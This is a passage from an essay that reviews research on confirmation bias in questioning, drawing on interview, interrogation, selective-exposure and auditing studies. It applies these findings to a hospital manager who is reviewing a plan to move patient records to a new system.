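Their "confirmatory" questions are also positive tests, and a positive test can be a hard test of a hypothesis. They acknowledge this, citing Klayman and Ha, and say that such a strategy may not be inherently unreasonable. They agree with Burchell that people rarely write leading questions. None of their students' questions were as leading as the ones in Minnesota. For example, the Minnesota list asked what someone would do to liven up a party, while a student in Texas asked whether someone would be inclined to liven one up.

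Over 70% of the questions favoured one trait or the other in the Texas experiment, compared with fewer than half at Warwick. Some of the gap may come from the coding, which depends on judgement. Burchell's judges agreed with each other on only 70% of the questions, compared with 93% in Texas. Swann and Giuliano counted three studies, including their own, in which people came up with confirming questions on their own, and two others that found either no preference or an unreliable one. The tendency seems real but small, and dependent on the task.

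### When people are already fairly sure

Burchell distinguishes a hypothesis (something to be tested) from an expectation (a belief about how the test will come out). A reviewer who leans towards approval usually has both. Swann and Giuliano's second experiment dealt with the expectation. They told 68 students that someone had scored as an extravert or an introvert on a personality test. Half heard that the test was extremely accurate, and half that it was "wrong almost as often as it is right". Each student then chose eight questions from a list of 20, ten of which were leading.

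The students who distrusted the test chose about as many confirming questions as disconfirming ones (3.9 and 4.1 on average), while those who trusted it chose more confirming ones (4.7 and 3.3). The students who trusted the test also chose more leading questions that presupposed the expected trait (2.7, compared with 1.8 among those who distrusted it). These results suggest that people ask more questions that presuppose an answer when they are surer of it.

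Other results fit less well. Certainty made no noticeable difference in Snyder and Swann's first study. When Burchell varied certainty, students with good reason to expect an extravert chose more leading extravert questions (2.4 compared with 1.4), but those with good reason to expect an introvert chose no more leading introvert questions than anyone else. The instructions may explain part of this. Snyder and Swann, like Burchell, told people to check whether a description was right, while Swann and Giuliano told them to find out what somebody was like. Someone given that second task and an accurate test result might reasonably skip what she already knew and ask for details.

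A reviewer can switch from one of these tasks to the other without noticing. The hospital manager may start the meeting by asking whether a weekend is long enough to move the records and end it by asking how the staff will spend the Sunday. The later questions are sensible if she has already determined whether the plan will work, but they don't help her determine that.

Swann and Giuliano's third experiment examined why people choose the questions they do. First, 56 students wrote questions to test for either extraversion or introversion. They then heard six questions from the Minnesota list and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they could learn from the answers to each. Students who had been testing for extraversion rated the extravert questions 4.18 on average and the introvert questions 3.72. Those who had been testing for introversion rated the introvert questions 4.13 and the extravert questions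 3.63.

Swann and Giuliano argued against Trope and Bassok that if confirming questions look more diagnostic to the person asking them, it makes little sense to say that people prefer diagnostic questions *instead of* confirming ones. This is a fair point about intentions, and it suggests that a one-sided reviewer may honestly believe she is asking the most useful questions. The argument is weaker as a claim about how well people choose, because students in Bassok and Trope's studies picked the better questions in every condition, so they could evidently tell good questions from bad to some extent. A half-point shift on a five-point scale could tilt their choices towards one trait while leaving them able to recognise better questions.

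### How a harmless preference can still mislead

Even questions that aren't leading can draw too much agreement. Swann and Giuliano cite an unpublished study by Wyer, Strack and Fuhrman in which people answered ordinary yes/no questions about themselves. People asked about extraversion, such as whether they thought they were popular, said yes 82% of the time, and people asked about introversion, such as whether they ever felt ill at ease, said yes 74% of the time. If the two groups were alike, on average at least 56% of people would have said yes to both kinds of question. An interviewer who asked only one kind could therefore see the same person as extraverted or introverted, depending on which kind they asked.

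A subtler problem arises when a yes and a no give different amounts of information. *Confirming expectations in asymmetric and symmetric social hypothesis testing* (Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues, 2012) calls such questions asymmetric. For example, you might test whether someone is dishonest by asking if he has ever been in prison. A yes is unlikely but would tell you a lot, while a no would tell you little, since plenty of dishonest people have never been to prison. This question is asymmetrically confirming because the stronger answer is the one that would confirm your hypothesis. When a question is asymmetrically disconfirming, the stronger and less likely answer would count against your hypothesis. A symmetric question has equally strong answers either way.

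Reviewers can ask all three kinds of question. The percentages below are invented and apply to a reviewer who initially thinks the plan has a 50% chance of being sound.

| Question | Kind | Reassuring answer if sound | Reassuring answer if flawed | Chance plan is sound after a reassuring answer | Chance after a worrying one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did this part of the trial ever crash? | Asymmetrically disconfirming | 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% |
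| Has an outside team repeated the trial successfully? | Asymmetrically confirming | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |
| Were the copied records complete when you checked them? | Symmetric | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

Asking about crashes is reasonable. On these figures the reviewer will probably hear that there were none, which should reassure her slightly, but hearing that there was one should worry her a lot. Skov and Sherman (1986) and Slowiaczek, Klayman and colleagues (1992) found that people prefer questions of this first kind. Rusconi and colleagues report that both groups of researchers took the preference as a sign that people want to confirm their hypothesis, because such questions are likely to get a confirming answer.

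This preference is harmless by itself, because someone who weighs both answers correctly won't become overconfident on average. Slowiaczek and colleagues also studied a second habit that makes it harmful. People tend to treat a yes and a no to the same question as about equally informative, even when one should change their opinion much more. Someone who mostly asks questions that are likely to get a reassuring answer, but one that is only weak evidence, will then give that answer too much weight, or the rare worrying answer too little.

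This error could grow large over several questions. Suppose the reviewer asks the crash question about ten separate parts of the trial, and the answers are independent of each other. A flawed plan would typically give her five reassuring answers and five worrying ones. If she treats them as equally strong, they cancel out, and she still puts the chance that the plan is sound at 50%. But each reassuring answer should multiply the odds that the plan is sound by 1.8, and each worrying one should divide them by 5. After all ten answers, she should put the chance below 1%.

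Participants in the experiment that McKenzie reports did better than that. With answers of similar strength, they gave the unfavourable answer too little weight but still reacted to it more strongly than to the favourable one. Someone who kept reacting that way would end up at about 7% after the same ten answers and would still reject the plan. The error matters more if she asks only two or three questions, or if she starts out almost certain that the plan is sound.

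It is less clear whether people choose asymmetric questions because they want to hear a confirming answer. Poletiek and Berndsen (2000) found that people doing realistic tasks had the opposite preference, choosing questions whose confirming answer would be strong evidence but unlikely. They too interpreted this as a wish to confirm, so researchers have attributed opposite choices to the same motive. Rusconi and colleagues tried to settle the matter by asking people which answer they expected.

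In the first study by Rusconi and colleagues, 75 Italian students chose questions to find out whether an unnamed person had traits such as creativity or dishonesty, then estimated how likely each answer was. They generally expected confirming answers, most clearly for symmetric questions. In the second study, 83 students expected the confirming answer to 71% of the symmetric questions they chose and to just under 60% of each asymmetric kind. Independent judges also estimated how likely the answers really were. Compared with the judges' estimates, the students clearly overestimated the chance of a confirming answer only for symmetric questions.

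The wording had an even larger effect. Students expected confirmation from virtually every symmetric question they chose when a yes would confirm the trait, but from only a third to a half of them when a no would. So much of what looks like an expectation of being right may be an expectation of hearing yes. The hospital manager could ask "Did the records copy?" or "Did any records fail to copy?" to learn much the same fact, but she may be more prepared for bad news when she asks the second.

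### How far a stranger's personality resembles a plan

In most of these experiments, participants chose or wrote questions that nobody answered. Snyder and Swann's second study and Burchell's two interview experiments included only 112 interviews in total, and all the interviewees were instructed to be open. The experiments therefore can't show whether a reviewer would notice that a proposer was hiding something, or press him when he avoided a question.

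The students also had little at stake. One who misjudged a stranger's extraversion lost nothing, except a chance at $25 in one study. Even that prize could reward only the choice of questions, because Snyder and Swann had no interviews to show whose questions worked best. A reviewer might try harder when patients' records are at risk, but she might also have stronger reasons to want a particular answer.

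Personality is also unusually easy to ask leading questions about. Almost everyone has been talkative on some occasions and shy on others, so a person can truthfully give examples of either. Many facts about a plan don't allow this. If the trial run took 70 hours, the head of computing can't truthfully say it took 40.

In another respect, a plan is harder to question, because it can fail in many ways, most of which nobody has described. The students had little trouble thinking of questions about the opposite of an extravert because everyone knows what such a person is like. Bassok and Trope could put that alternative on a card, but the manager would have to think of the pharmacy's separate database herself.

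### Choosing what to read after taking a side

A reviewer who is tired of system failures hopes that the new system will work, whereas the students had no particular reason to hope that a stranger was an extravert. The closest laboratory evidence on people like her concerns *selective exposure*, which means choosing to read or hear information that supports a decision or view one already favours. In a typical experiment, people state an opinion or make a choice, then see a list of articles for and against it and say which they would like to read.

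Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, combined 91 such studies covering nearly 8,000 participants. On average, people preferred supporting over opposing information by 0.36 standard deviations, or odds of nearly two to one. They therefore still chose a good deal of opposing material.

The preference for supporting information varied widely around this average. It was stronger among people who held their view with conviction, whose values were involved, or who were generally closed-minded. It was weaker when people had received support for their view just before choosing. In some studies it reversed, and people preferred to read opposing information when it would help them achieve a goal they had at the time.

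This last result may matter most for approvals. A manager who will have to run the hospital after a move can use bad news about the plan, but a manager who only needs the file signed by a deadline has much less use for it. The same person could read selectively in the second role and not in the first.

In Hart and colleagues' analysis, people who were more confident in their view showed less preference for supporting information, the opposite of what Swann and Giuliano's experiment might suggest. The two findings are compatible if confidence leads people to take the main point for granted when they ask questions, but also reduces their need for reassurance. A reviewer who wants to approve a plan but is unsure of it would then be the most likely to look for reassuring documents.

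Organisations often approve plans in groups, and Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues (2000), in *Biased Information Search in Group Decision Making*, studied groups of people from business. Each participant considered an investment case and made a preliminary choice. The groups then met, took a provisional decision, and chose which further articles to read before making it final. They preferred articles that supported their provisional decision, and this preference was stronger when more members had made the same preliminary choice.

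That design comes closer to plan review than the extravert studies do, because experienced people considered a proposed course of action and could seek more information before committing. Disagreement within the group seems to have reduced the bias, although disagreement arranged as a remedy may not work in the same way as genuine disagreement. But the investment was fictional, so nobody could lose money. The participants also chose from articles already labelled as for or against. A reviewer questioning a proposer has no such labels, and the most damaging facts about a plan may come out only in answer to questions she hasn't thought of.

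## Experiments with live interviews and question wording

In *Another look at confirmatory strategies during a real interview*, Leyens (1989) compared people who were interviewing somebody with people who were only preparing questions for a future interview. Across two experiments, the people in live interviews slanted their questions more towards their hypothesis. Interviewers also have to keep the conversation going, and questions that favour their hypothesis may make this easier.

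Burchell found less bias in live interviews, but he was comparing two separate experiments, and only women took part in the second. So it is still unclear whether interviewing someone face to face makes a person's questions more or less one-sided.

The two researchers do agree that questions were more one-sided at the start of an interview than at the end. If the same is true of the hospital manager, her first few questions to the head of computing will probably be her least challenging, and a meeting that ends early will consist mostly of those.

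Swann and Giuliano had found that people choose more confirming questions when they are surer of a belief, but Leyens doubted that certainty explained his results. He thought a more likely explanation was that slanted questions make the interview go more smoothly. For example, someone who seems outgoing will probably enjoy talking about parties and may not enjoy explaining when she feels shy. Dardenne, Yzerbyt and Leyens (1997), in *Recherche d'information. Partie II*, complain that researchers have very often studied how people judge each other as if accuracy were the only goal.

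Leyens, Dardenne and Fiske (1998), in *Why and under what circumstances is a hypothesis-consistent testing strategy preferred*, asked observers to rate how informative and how empathic various interview questions were. Some questions matched the interviewer's hypothesis, meaning that they asked about the trait she was testing for. When the interviewer's task was to form an impression of someone, observers rated matching questions and diagnostic questions as especially informative. When her task was to verify an impression, they rated leading questions as especially informative. They thought matching and leading questions showed empathy in both settings.

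In a second study, participants who expected to interview an introvert or an extravert favoured questions that matched that trait, especially if their goal was to show empathy. They also chose more diagnostic questions than leading ones. This fits poorly with Leyens's earlier remark that his interviewers were not especially concerned with how diagnostic their questions were, although participants in the second study were again only preparing for an interview.

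Approving a plan is more like checking an impression than forming one. If the hospital manager asks, "What are you most pleased with in the trial?", the head of computing will find her pleasant to deal with and a colleague sitting in may think it a good question, so neither has a reason to stop her.

### Interviewers who suspect cheating

Several experiments have instead led interviewers to expect to find something wrong. In *Behavioral confirmation in the interrogation room*, Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) had 52 people interrogate 52 others about a mock theft that only some of the suspects had committed. They told some interrogators that most suspects were guilty, and others that most were innocent.

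Interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques and were more likely to judge the suspect guilty. They also pressed harder for a confession, particularly when the suspect was innocent. One possible reason is that innocent people keep denying the theft, which an interrogator convinced of their guilt may take for stubbornness.

The verdicts alone don't establish a bias, since anyone with good information that most suspects are guilty should convict more of them. The second phase of the experiment is more troubling, because the interrogators' expectations evidently changed the interviews in ways other people could hear. Neutral observers listened to recordings of the suspect, the interrogator or both, and judged suspects more defensive and somewhat more guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt.

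A reviewer who leans towards approval resembles the interrogators who expected innocence. Those interrogators asked fewer questions that presumed guilt than the ones who expected guilt, which is consistent with the idea that favourable expectations lead to softer questions. But every interrogator expected either guilt or innocence, so the comparison can't show whether expecting innocence made interrogators gentler than usual or expecting guilt made them harsher.

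Kassin and colleagues varied what the interrogators believed, which changed their wording along with everything else they did. *Role of Confirmation Bias in Suspect Interviews* (Hill, Memon and McGeorge, 2008) studied belief and wording separately, with undergraduates at a British university. In the first study, 61 students wrote questions for someone who might have cheated on a task. Those who had reason to expect guilt wrote more questions that presumed it, so the effect doesn't depend on choosing questions from a ready-made list.

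Next, 45 other students, some guilty of cheating and some innocent, answered either guilt-presumptive or neutral questions. Confessions were related to whether the students had cheated, but not to how the interviewer worded the questions. With only 45 people, Hill and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect. Finally, 58 students listened to some of the recordings and rated how the suspects spoke. The ratings differed with the style of questioning, in a way Hill and colleagues describe as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

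### Questions that try to prove the interviewer wrong

In *Articulating guilt?* (2020), Adams-Quackenbush, Vrij and colleagues let people form their own view of a suspect. About a hundred online participants read a short training text on gathering information fairly, then some facts about a person suspected of academic cheating, and wrote ten questions for him. Of these, 47 decided that he was guilty and 59 wanted more information. The typical participant in the first group wrote five accusatory questions, compared with three in the second. Since the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, the beliefs may not have caused the difference, and people who are quick to judge someone guilty may simply be blunter.

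The second study used 33 pairs of participants. One member of each pair tasted fruit juices, then tried to match them to their brands to win a £5 gift card. The tasters did this alone in a room with covered bottles, and none of them peeked, though it would have been easy. The other member, the interviewer, read supposed observations of the taster's behaviour, which the researchers had written beforehand. Each interviewer wrote five questions, explained the purpose of each, and chose three to ask.

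Before asking anything, six interviewers thought the taster was guilty, one thought he was innocent and 26 wanted more information. They asked 99 questions in total. Based on the published percentages, only about seven of these were attempts to disprove guilt or find another explanation, and the undecided interviewers asked all of them.

The seven interviewers who had already made up their minds asked no questions that could prove a suspicion wrong, but they asked only 21 questions in total, so this could easily be chance. More surprisingly, the undecided interviewers sought confirmation almost as often (41% of their questions, compared with 43%), and they too asked few questions that could prove a suspicion wrong.

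In a further round, the interviewers asked three questions supplied by the researchers. Their verdicts then split almost evenly between guilt and innocence. Every suspect was innocent, yet eight of the 26 interviewers who had started undecided now judged their suspect guilty. Misleading case facts must have contributed to these errors. Interviewers who reached a guilty verdict mostly cited how the suspect behaved, while those who reached an innocent verdict mostly cited what the suspect said.

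A reviewer can make the same mistake in the other direction. If the manager approves the move because the head of computing seemed relaxed, she is relying on his mood without having learned anything about the records.

### How a question turns into evidence

These experiments suggest a loop in which a belief shapes the questions, the questions shape the answers, and the answers strengthen the belief. In *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) examined the later steps and proposed two ways a leading question can mislead people who hear it. Listeners may assume that nobody would ask such a question without grounds, and so treat the question as evidence. Or they may notice that the answer fits the belief but overlook that the question prompted it.

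To test this, they recorded women answering six extravert questions and six introvert questions from Snyder and Swann's list. In the first experiment, 121 male students each heard the questions alone, the answers alone or both, from either the extravert or the introvert set. They then rated the woman from 1 (introverted) to 7 (extraverted). Another 34 heard no interview and gave an average rating of 4.40.

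Students who heard only the extravert questions, without the answers, rated the woman 4.98, while those who heard only the introvert questions rated her 3.77. They could tell that the questions were biased, and the more biased they thought the questions were, the more extreme their ratings tended to be. They seem to have reasoned that the interviewer must have known something about her.

Students who heard both questions and answers drew similar conclusions about the woman (5.25 and 3.66), but they noticed no more bias in the questions than students who hadn't heard the interview. They apparently stopped paying attention to the questions once they had answers to think about.

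In the second experiment, Swann and colleagues told half of 198 students that the interviewer had never met the woman and had drawn the questions at random from a fishbowl. The table shows how many points more extraverted the woman seemed, on the same scale, after the extravert questions than after the introvert ones.

| What students heard | Told nothing about where the questions came from | Told that they came from a fishbowl |
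| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions only | 1.31 | −0.02 |
| Answers only | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| Questions and answers | 1.22 | 0.95 |

Knowing that the questions were random stopped students from treating the questions as evidence, but it did little to stop them from trusting the answers those questions had produced.

The answers were persuasive because the women cooperated. Swann and colleagues also re-examined 40 of Snyder and Swann's interviews and found that interviewees accepted the premise of a leading question 97% of the time, whether or not they had the trait it assumed. The researchers point out that few people would accept an absurd premise, such as that they had once eaten a neighbour. Refusals to more ordinary questions are extremely rare, though one very introverted man, asked how he livened up parties, replied that he had never been to one.

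In plan review, the people most likely to be misled may be those who listen to the interview or read the minutes. Suppose the manager asks, "Since the trial went so well, when can staff training begin?" The hospital's board may infer that she has seen the trial results, although she may only have heard that they were good. The head of computing then gives a date in March. The minutes now contain an apparent endorsement of the trial and a confident answer, even though nobody has examined any records.

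It is less clear that the manager would mislead herself. Burchell's interviewers, who knew they had asked one-sided questions, did not reach one-sided conclusions. The conclusions of Kassin's interrogators did vary with their expectations, but partly because they had been told how many suspects were guilty. No experiment here tests the whole sequence from a favourable belief to a soft question, a comfortable answer and unjustified approval of a plan. The steps were studied separately, mostly in judgements about people.

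### Asking people who have something to hide

The women in Swann's recordings had no reason to conceal anything. Minson and colleagues studied people who would gain by hiding a problem, or who might at least be embarrassed to admit one. Their four studies compared general, positive-assumption and negative-assumption questions. The table gives the percentage of people who disclosed the problem.

| Who answered and what they could hide | General question | Positive assumption | Negative assumption |
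| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1: 900 online workers; false sick days, gossip or personal use of work time | 0% | 18.8% | 28.0% |
| Study 2: 101 people playing hiring managers; complaints from staff | 12.1% | 39.4% | 100% |
| Study 3: 219 people selling a used iPod; two crashes that wiped its music | 8.1% | 61.1% | 89.0% |
| Study 4: online workers; personal email or social media at work | 1.1% | 6.8% | 29.7% |
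| Study 4: online workers; online gaming at work | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

The last two rows share a single group that received the general question, and the study had 500 participants altogether.

Study 2 comes closest to a review meeting because its conversations were face to face. Each participant played a manager at a consulting firm whose junior staff had sued it and were still complaining. An assistant posed as a job candidate, and the participant would earn an extra dollar if she took the job. The candidate always began by saying that the firm had had some trouble in the past. She then asked what the culture was like now, whether it was right that there had been no major complaints since the lawsuit, or how many major complaints there had been.

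Everyone who heard "how many" acknowledged the complaints. People who heard the general question talked more about perks such as free coffee and "Casual Jeans Fridays", mentioning an average of 1.94 out of three, compared with 0.66 among those who heard the negative-assumption question. Yet the three groups rated their own honesty about equally. A proposer who leaves out a serious problem may therefore feel that he answered properly, and asking him afterwards whether he was frank won't reveal much.

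The iPod sellers stood to gain 5% of the sale price. Of the sellers asked the general question, "What can you tell me about it?", 93.2% mentioned at least one good feature, but only 8.1% mentioned the crashes. Of those asked "What problems does it have?", 89.0% mentioned the crashes. The buyer could ask this without knowing what was wrong, just as a manager who has never heard of the pharmacy's separate database can ask, "What went wrong in the trial?"

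Some differences in the table are easy to overinterpret. The low figures for the general question don't all represent lies, because a manager who describes the firm's culture without mentioning complaints has answered the question, if selectively. The positive and negative questions in Studies 2 and 3 also differed in the form of answer they called for, not only in their assumptions. "It doesn't have any problems, does it?" can be answered yes or no, whereas "What problems does it have?" requires a list.

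Study 1 is a cleaner comparison because the two wordings were parallel ("you occasionally use work time for personal email or social media, right?" and "you don't occasionally use..., right?"). The advantage of presuming a problem was smaller there, 28.0% compared with 18.8%, and there was no clear difference for gossip. None of the studies included a specific but neutral question, such as "Have there been any complaints since the lawsuit?" Minson and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which matters for reviewers because many of their questions probably take that form.

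### What the person answering infers

To test their theory that people draw conclusions about the asker, Minson and colleagues had the iPod sellers rate the buyer's knowledge and assertiveness from 1 to 5.

| Question | Buyer's knowledge | Buyer's assertiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What can you tell me about it? | 2.30 | 2.83 |
| It doesn't have any problems, does it? | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| What problems does it have? | 3.72 | 3.78 |

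Minson and colleagues then estimated how much of the effect on honesty came from how knowledgeable and assertive the buyer seemed. Three coders had rated the honesty of each reply from 1 to 5. Mentioning problems, in either wording, raised the rating by 0.88 points. When the researchers allowed for how knowledgeable the buyer seemed, 0.50 points remained, so this impression accounted for about two fifths of the effect. Presuming that a problem existed raised the rating by 0.92 points compared with the other two wordings, and perceived assertiveness accounted for only about an eighth of that.

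Most of the second effect therefore has another explanation, perhaps simply that it is hard to answer "what problems?" without naming one. The sellers also gave their ratings after replying, so admitting to the crashes may have led them to conclude that the buyer was formidable, rather than that impression leading them to be honest.

Questions that presume an answer can make people think less of the person asking. In Study 4, people imagined that a job interviewer had asked them about their work habits, and then rated the interviewer's warmth and competence. Interviewers who asked the general question scored 4.85 on average. The score fell to 4.30 when they presumed that the person used work time for email or social media, and to 3.77 when they presumed online gaming, which is much rarer. The polite version of the gaming question, which presumed that the person didn't do it, still scored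 4.04.

The hiring managers in Study 2, by contrast, thought no less of candidates who asked presumptuous questions about complaints. They knew the complaints existed, so the question was fair. Minson and colleagues conclude that such questions suit common problems better than rare ones. If data often goes missing when hospitals change systems, "How many records were damaged?" should cause little offence. A manager should have some evidence before asking "How much did the supplier pay you?", which would be very offensive.

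Awkwardness may help explain the preference for comfortable questions that Leyens and colleagues found. The asker feels it immediately, while the benefit of a disclosed fault goes mostly to patients she will never meet.

### Presuming a fault and finding one that isn't there

In hypothesis-testing terms, "How many records were damaged?" is a positive test of the hypothesis that the plan has a fault. The interrogators who presumed guilt also used positive tests, and they ended up suspecting innocent people. So the same kind of question appears to both uncover real problems and create imaginary ones.

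Minson's studies could provide little evidence about the second danger. Every participant in Studies 2 and 3 had a real problem to disclose, so no one could raise a false alarm. The gaming question in Study 4 offers limited reassurance, because only 1.9% of people admitted to gaming when the interviewer presumed it. The presumption therefore led at most a few people to confess falsely to something unusual.

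The experiments with suspects suggest that the danger is mostly in how people come across when they answer. Hill's presumptive questions changed how people sounded but had no noticeable effect on who confessed. In the juice-tasting study, interviewers who judged someone guilty relied mainly on behaviour. So a reviewer who presumes a fault will probably get truthful answers from a proposer with nothing to hide, but in a tone that may seem suspicious.

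A rough calculation shows how differently the manager should treat the two. It assumes that she starts with a 70% chance that the plan is sound, that proposers who know of a fault in their plan disclose it as often as the iPod sellers did, and that proposers whose plans have no fault never report one. The real rates for proposers are unknown, so only the pattern of the results matters.

| Question | Proposers with a fault who don't mention it | Chance plan is sound if she hears of no fault |
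| --- | --- | --- |
| General | 91.9% | 72% |
| Positive assumption | 38.9% | 86% |
| Negative assumption | 11.0% | 95% |

A reviewer should hardly be reassured when the general question turns up no problems. The same answer to the negative-assumption question is strong evidence that there are none, because few people with a fault to report would give it. A reviewer who wants to approve a plan therefore has good reason to ask the harder question, since only its answer could justify much confidence.

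Suppose the head of computing sounds irritated when he says that no records were damaged. If 60% of proposers with a hidden fault would sound irritated at such a question, and 50% of those without one would too (invented figures), his tone should lower the manager's estimate by only about one percentage point. If she treats it as proof of concealment, she makes the interrogators' mistake. She can avoid most of the risk by asking for the error log, which doesn't depend on his mood.

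Questions that are too easy to answer cause a different kind of false alarm. Swann and colleagues' 97% figure concerned experiences that nearly everyone has had, and nearly every plan similarly has some problem. If the manager asks, "Which part of the plan worries you most?", a proposer with an excellent plan will politely name something, and the manager might then reject the plan over a minor problem such as a shortage of printers. Questions about a number or a recorded event are safer, because "none" is an acceptable answer that somebody can check.

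False alarms are also harmful, because the old system will go on failing if the manager postpones the move over a fault that doesn't exist. She should accept some unnecessary delay for a better chance of finding faults that could hurt patients. But she can't use these experiments to decide how much delay to accept, because they didn't measure how often a presumptuous question leads a reviewer to reject a sound plan.

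### How far suspects and sellers resemble a proposer

A proposer is more like the iPod seller than the suspect. Like the seller, he is offering something he wants accepted, and he can keep quiet about its defects without saying anything false. The suspect mostly has to defend himself. He also has little evidence besides his word, since he can't easily prove that he didn't lift the covers off some bottles, whereas the head of computing can bring test results.

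The seller, however, was dealing with a stranger over a computer and would never hear from her again. If the head of computing conceals a fault, he'll still be working at the hospital when it's discovered. That should make him more candid than a seller, or at least more careful about which faults he conceals. But he also has far more at stake than a dollar or a share of the price of an iPod, which may make him less candid.

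Rank could matter too. The people in Minson's studies were of roughly equal status, and Minson and colleagues suggest that employees may answer a manager's assertive questions honestly, while managers may react badly to the same questions from a subordinate. If so, "How many were damaged?" would work well for a hospital manager questioning her own head of computing, but a junior analyst who asked it about a director's plan might get a worse reaction. These studies don't show whether an AI proposer would respond to the asker's apparent knowledge or assertiveness as the sellers did.

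The largest difference is what the person answering knows. Minson's managers and sellers had read about the problem minutes earlier and only had to decide whether to mention it. A proposer is often sincerely mistaken, as the head of computing would be about the drug allergies, and he can't disclose a fault he hasn't discovered, however the question is worded. A hard question might still lead him to go back and look, but none of these experiments gave people the chance to do that.

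## Evidence from auditors and job interviewers

Auditors also question people who may be mistaken or hiding something, but they can ask for documents as well as answers. Their work closely resembles a reviewer's. A company's managers draw up accounts they want accepted, and an auditor from an outside firm questions the managers, examines the evidence and decides whether to endorse the accounts.

Auditors have more reason than most people to ask hard questions, because investors may sue them and regulators may punish them if they miss a serious error. Auditing standards also require *professional scepticism* throughout an audit. *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory* (Nolder and Kadous, 2018) describes this as questioning whether evidence is reliable, watching for signs of fraud and of bias among managers, and assessing the evidence critically. Some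 firms train their staff to be sceptical. *What Makes a Good Environment for Auditor Scepticism and Challenge* (2022), by Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes one firm that hired actors to play difficult, biased managers in a mock audit, and another that teaches auditors to avoid confirmation bias.

Auditing differs from reviewing a plan mainly in that most of an audit concerns the past rather than the future. The two are most alike where the accounts depend on managers' forecasts, such as a forecast of how much a manufacturer will spend on warranty repairs.

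### Which evidence auditors choose

Experiments on auditors conflict. Some have found them prone to confirmation bias and others have not, as Muñoz-Izquierdo, Camacho-Miñano and colleagues (2024) note in *Is auditor financial decision-making affected by prior audit report information?*

One of the more favourable results comes from a master's thesis at Edith Cowan University in Australia. Das (2016), in *The effect of hypothesis framing, prior expectation and professional trait scepticism*, compared US-based auditors with accounting students at an Australian university. Participants assessed whether a company was a *going concern*, meaning that it could stay in business for the foreseeable future, and selected evidence to help them decide. The study repeated and extended an experiment by Trotman and Sng (1989), which had varied the hypothesis that auditors tested. Some participants considered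 whether the company would fail, and others whether it was viable. Das also varied whether the company's financial ratios looked weak or strong.

Auditors at every level, from juniors to partners, tended to choose disconfirming evidence, while students tended to choose confirming evidence. Das attributes the difference mainly to the consequences of missing a company that goes on to fail, a mistake he suggests auditors have learned to fear but students haven't yet.

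This explanation is plausible, but Das varied the hypothesis and the ratios, not the penalty. Participants faced no liability for their answers in the online survey, so if liability mattered, it must have been through habits the auditors had formed at work. The two groups also differed in country and experience, and probably in age. Some of the difference in their results could come from who stays in the profession.

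The explanation also predicts that auditors who are penalized for missing a failing company will look for signs of failure, whatever hypothesis they are testing. Those signs disconfirm the hypothesis that the company is viable but confirm the hypothesis that it will fail, so the penalty should not create a general preference for disconfirming evidence.

Another experiment fits this prediction fairly well. O'Reilly, Reisch and Leitch (2017), in *Do experienced auditors have a bias for confirmatory audit evidence?*, gave 97 experienced auditors a routine audit task. Each received early information that either supported an account balance or cast doubt on it. This information came from the client's chief financial officer for some auditors and from a partner in an audit firm for others.

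O'Reilly and colleagues studied whether auditors look for evidence that confirms an initial belief. Auditors chose more confirmatory evidence when the financial officer gave them negative information than when he gave them positive information. After bad news, this presumably meant looking for more signs that the balance was wrong. The difference is sensible, since a financial officer has little reason to invent problems in his own accounts.

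When the early information was positive, auditors who heard it from the partner chose more confirmatory evidence than those who heard the same information from the financial officer. All the auditors were experienced, and the researchers decided which source each one heard from, so differences in training or liability are unlikely to explain this result. Auditors' scepticism seems to depend partly on who gives them the information.

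Trusting the partner more may be reasonable, because he has less to gain from making the accounts look good. But he may only be repeating what the client told him. The hospital manager could make the same mistake if she questions the head of computing closely, then relaxes when the finance director, whose only source is the head of computing, tells her that the plan looks sound.

An earlier approval can have a similar effect. Muñoz-Izquierdo and colleagues asked 175 auditors with less than a year's experience to suggest an audit opinion on an imaginary company. Some saw a positive, moderately negative or negative opinion from the previous year, and others saw none. Those who saw a previous opinion tended to give opinions closer to it. In a second experiment with 83 auditors, the previous opinion had less influence on more experienced auditors, though only 20 of the 83 had more than three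 years' experience.

Muñoz-Izquierdo and colleagues treat the influence of last year's audit opinion as confirmation bias, but that opinion is also evidence about the company, because an auditor reached it after examining the company. Ignoring it would be a mistake too. Showing bias would require knowing how much weight the old opinion deserved.

Das also measured how sceptical his participants were by temperament, using a questionnaire that he cut from 30 items to 16. At first, scepticism seemed to affect the students' choice of evidence and to have only a marginal effect on the auditors'. When he allowed for the hypothesis and the financial ratios, it had an effect among the auditors but not among the students. Because the result changes so much with the analysis, it is a poor basis for choosing sceptical people as reviewers.

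### When auditors accept an explanation

In these experiments, auditors mostly chose among pieces of evidence. In a real audit they also question the client's staff, a procedure called *inquiry*. They usually take notes during the questioning, and can find it hard to ask questions, take in the answers and write at the same time.

Under American auditing standards, asking questions does not by itself provide sufficient evidence that the accounts are free of *material misstatement*, meaning an error large enough to matter to somebody relying on them. The auditor has to corroborate the answers, for example by comparing them with what she already knows about the business and with other evidence from the audit.

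The rule concerns evidence that an error is absent. When someone admits a serious error, the auditor usually has enough reason to act, but a denial gives her only that person's word. The hospital manager could adopt the same rule. She can halt the move on the head of computing's word alone if he tells her that the drug allergies didn't copy, but she should ask to see the records if he tells her that everything did.

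*Eliminating biases that jeopardize audit quality* (Brewster, Butler and Watkins, Journal of Accountancy, 2019) cites research suggesting that as many as a third of auditors may not always follow the rule and corroborate a client's explanation of an unexpected problem. It also cites a research review which found that even experienced auditors stop looking when an explanation seems plausible, and tend to give it too much weight compared with other evidence.

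In 2017, staff at the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, reported that some auditors had sought only evidence that would support managers' judgements. They were most concerned about areas that depend on those judgements, which are also the parts of an audit most like reviewing a plan.

Listening carefully can even make matters worse. In an earlier experiment, Brewster asked auditors to recall the facts about a client. Those who didn't understand the client's business well could recall its false explanations instead of the accurate information they had worked out earlier. A reviewer who relies on her memory of a meeting may therefore mistake the proposer's account for something she knew independently.

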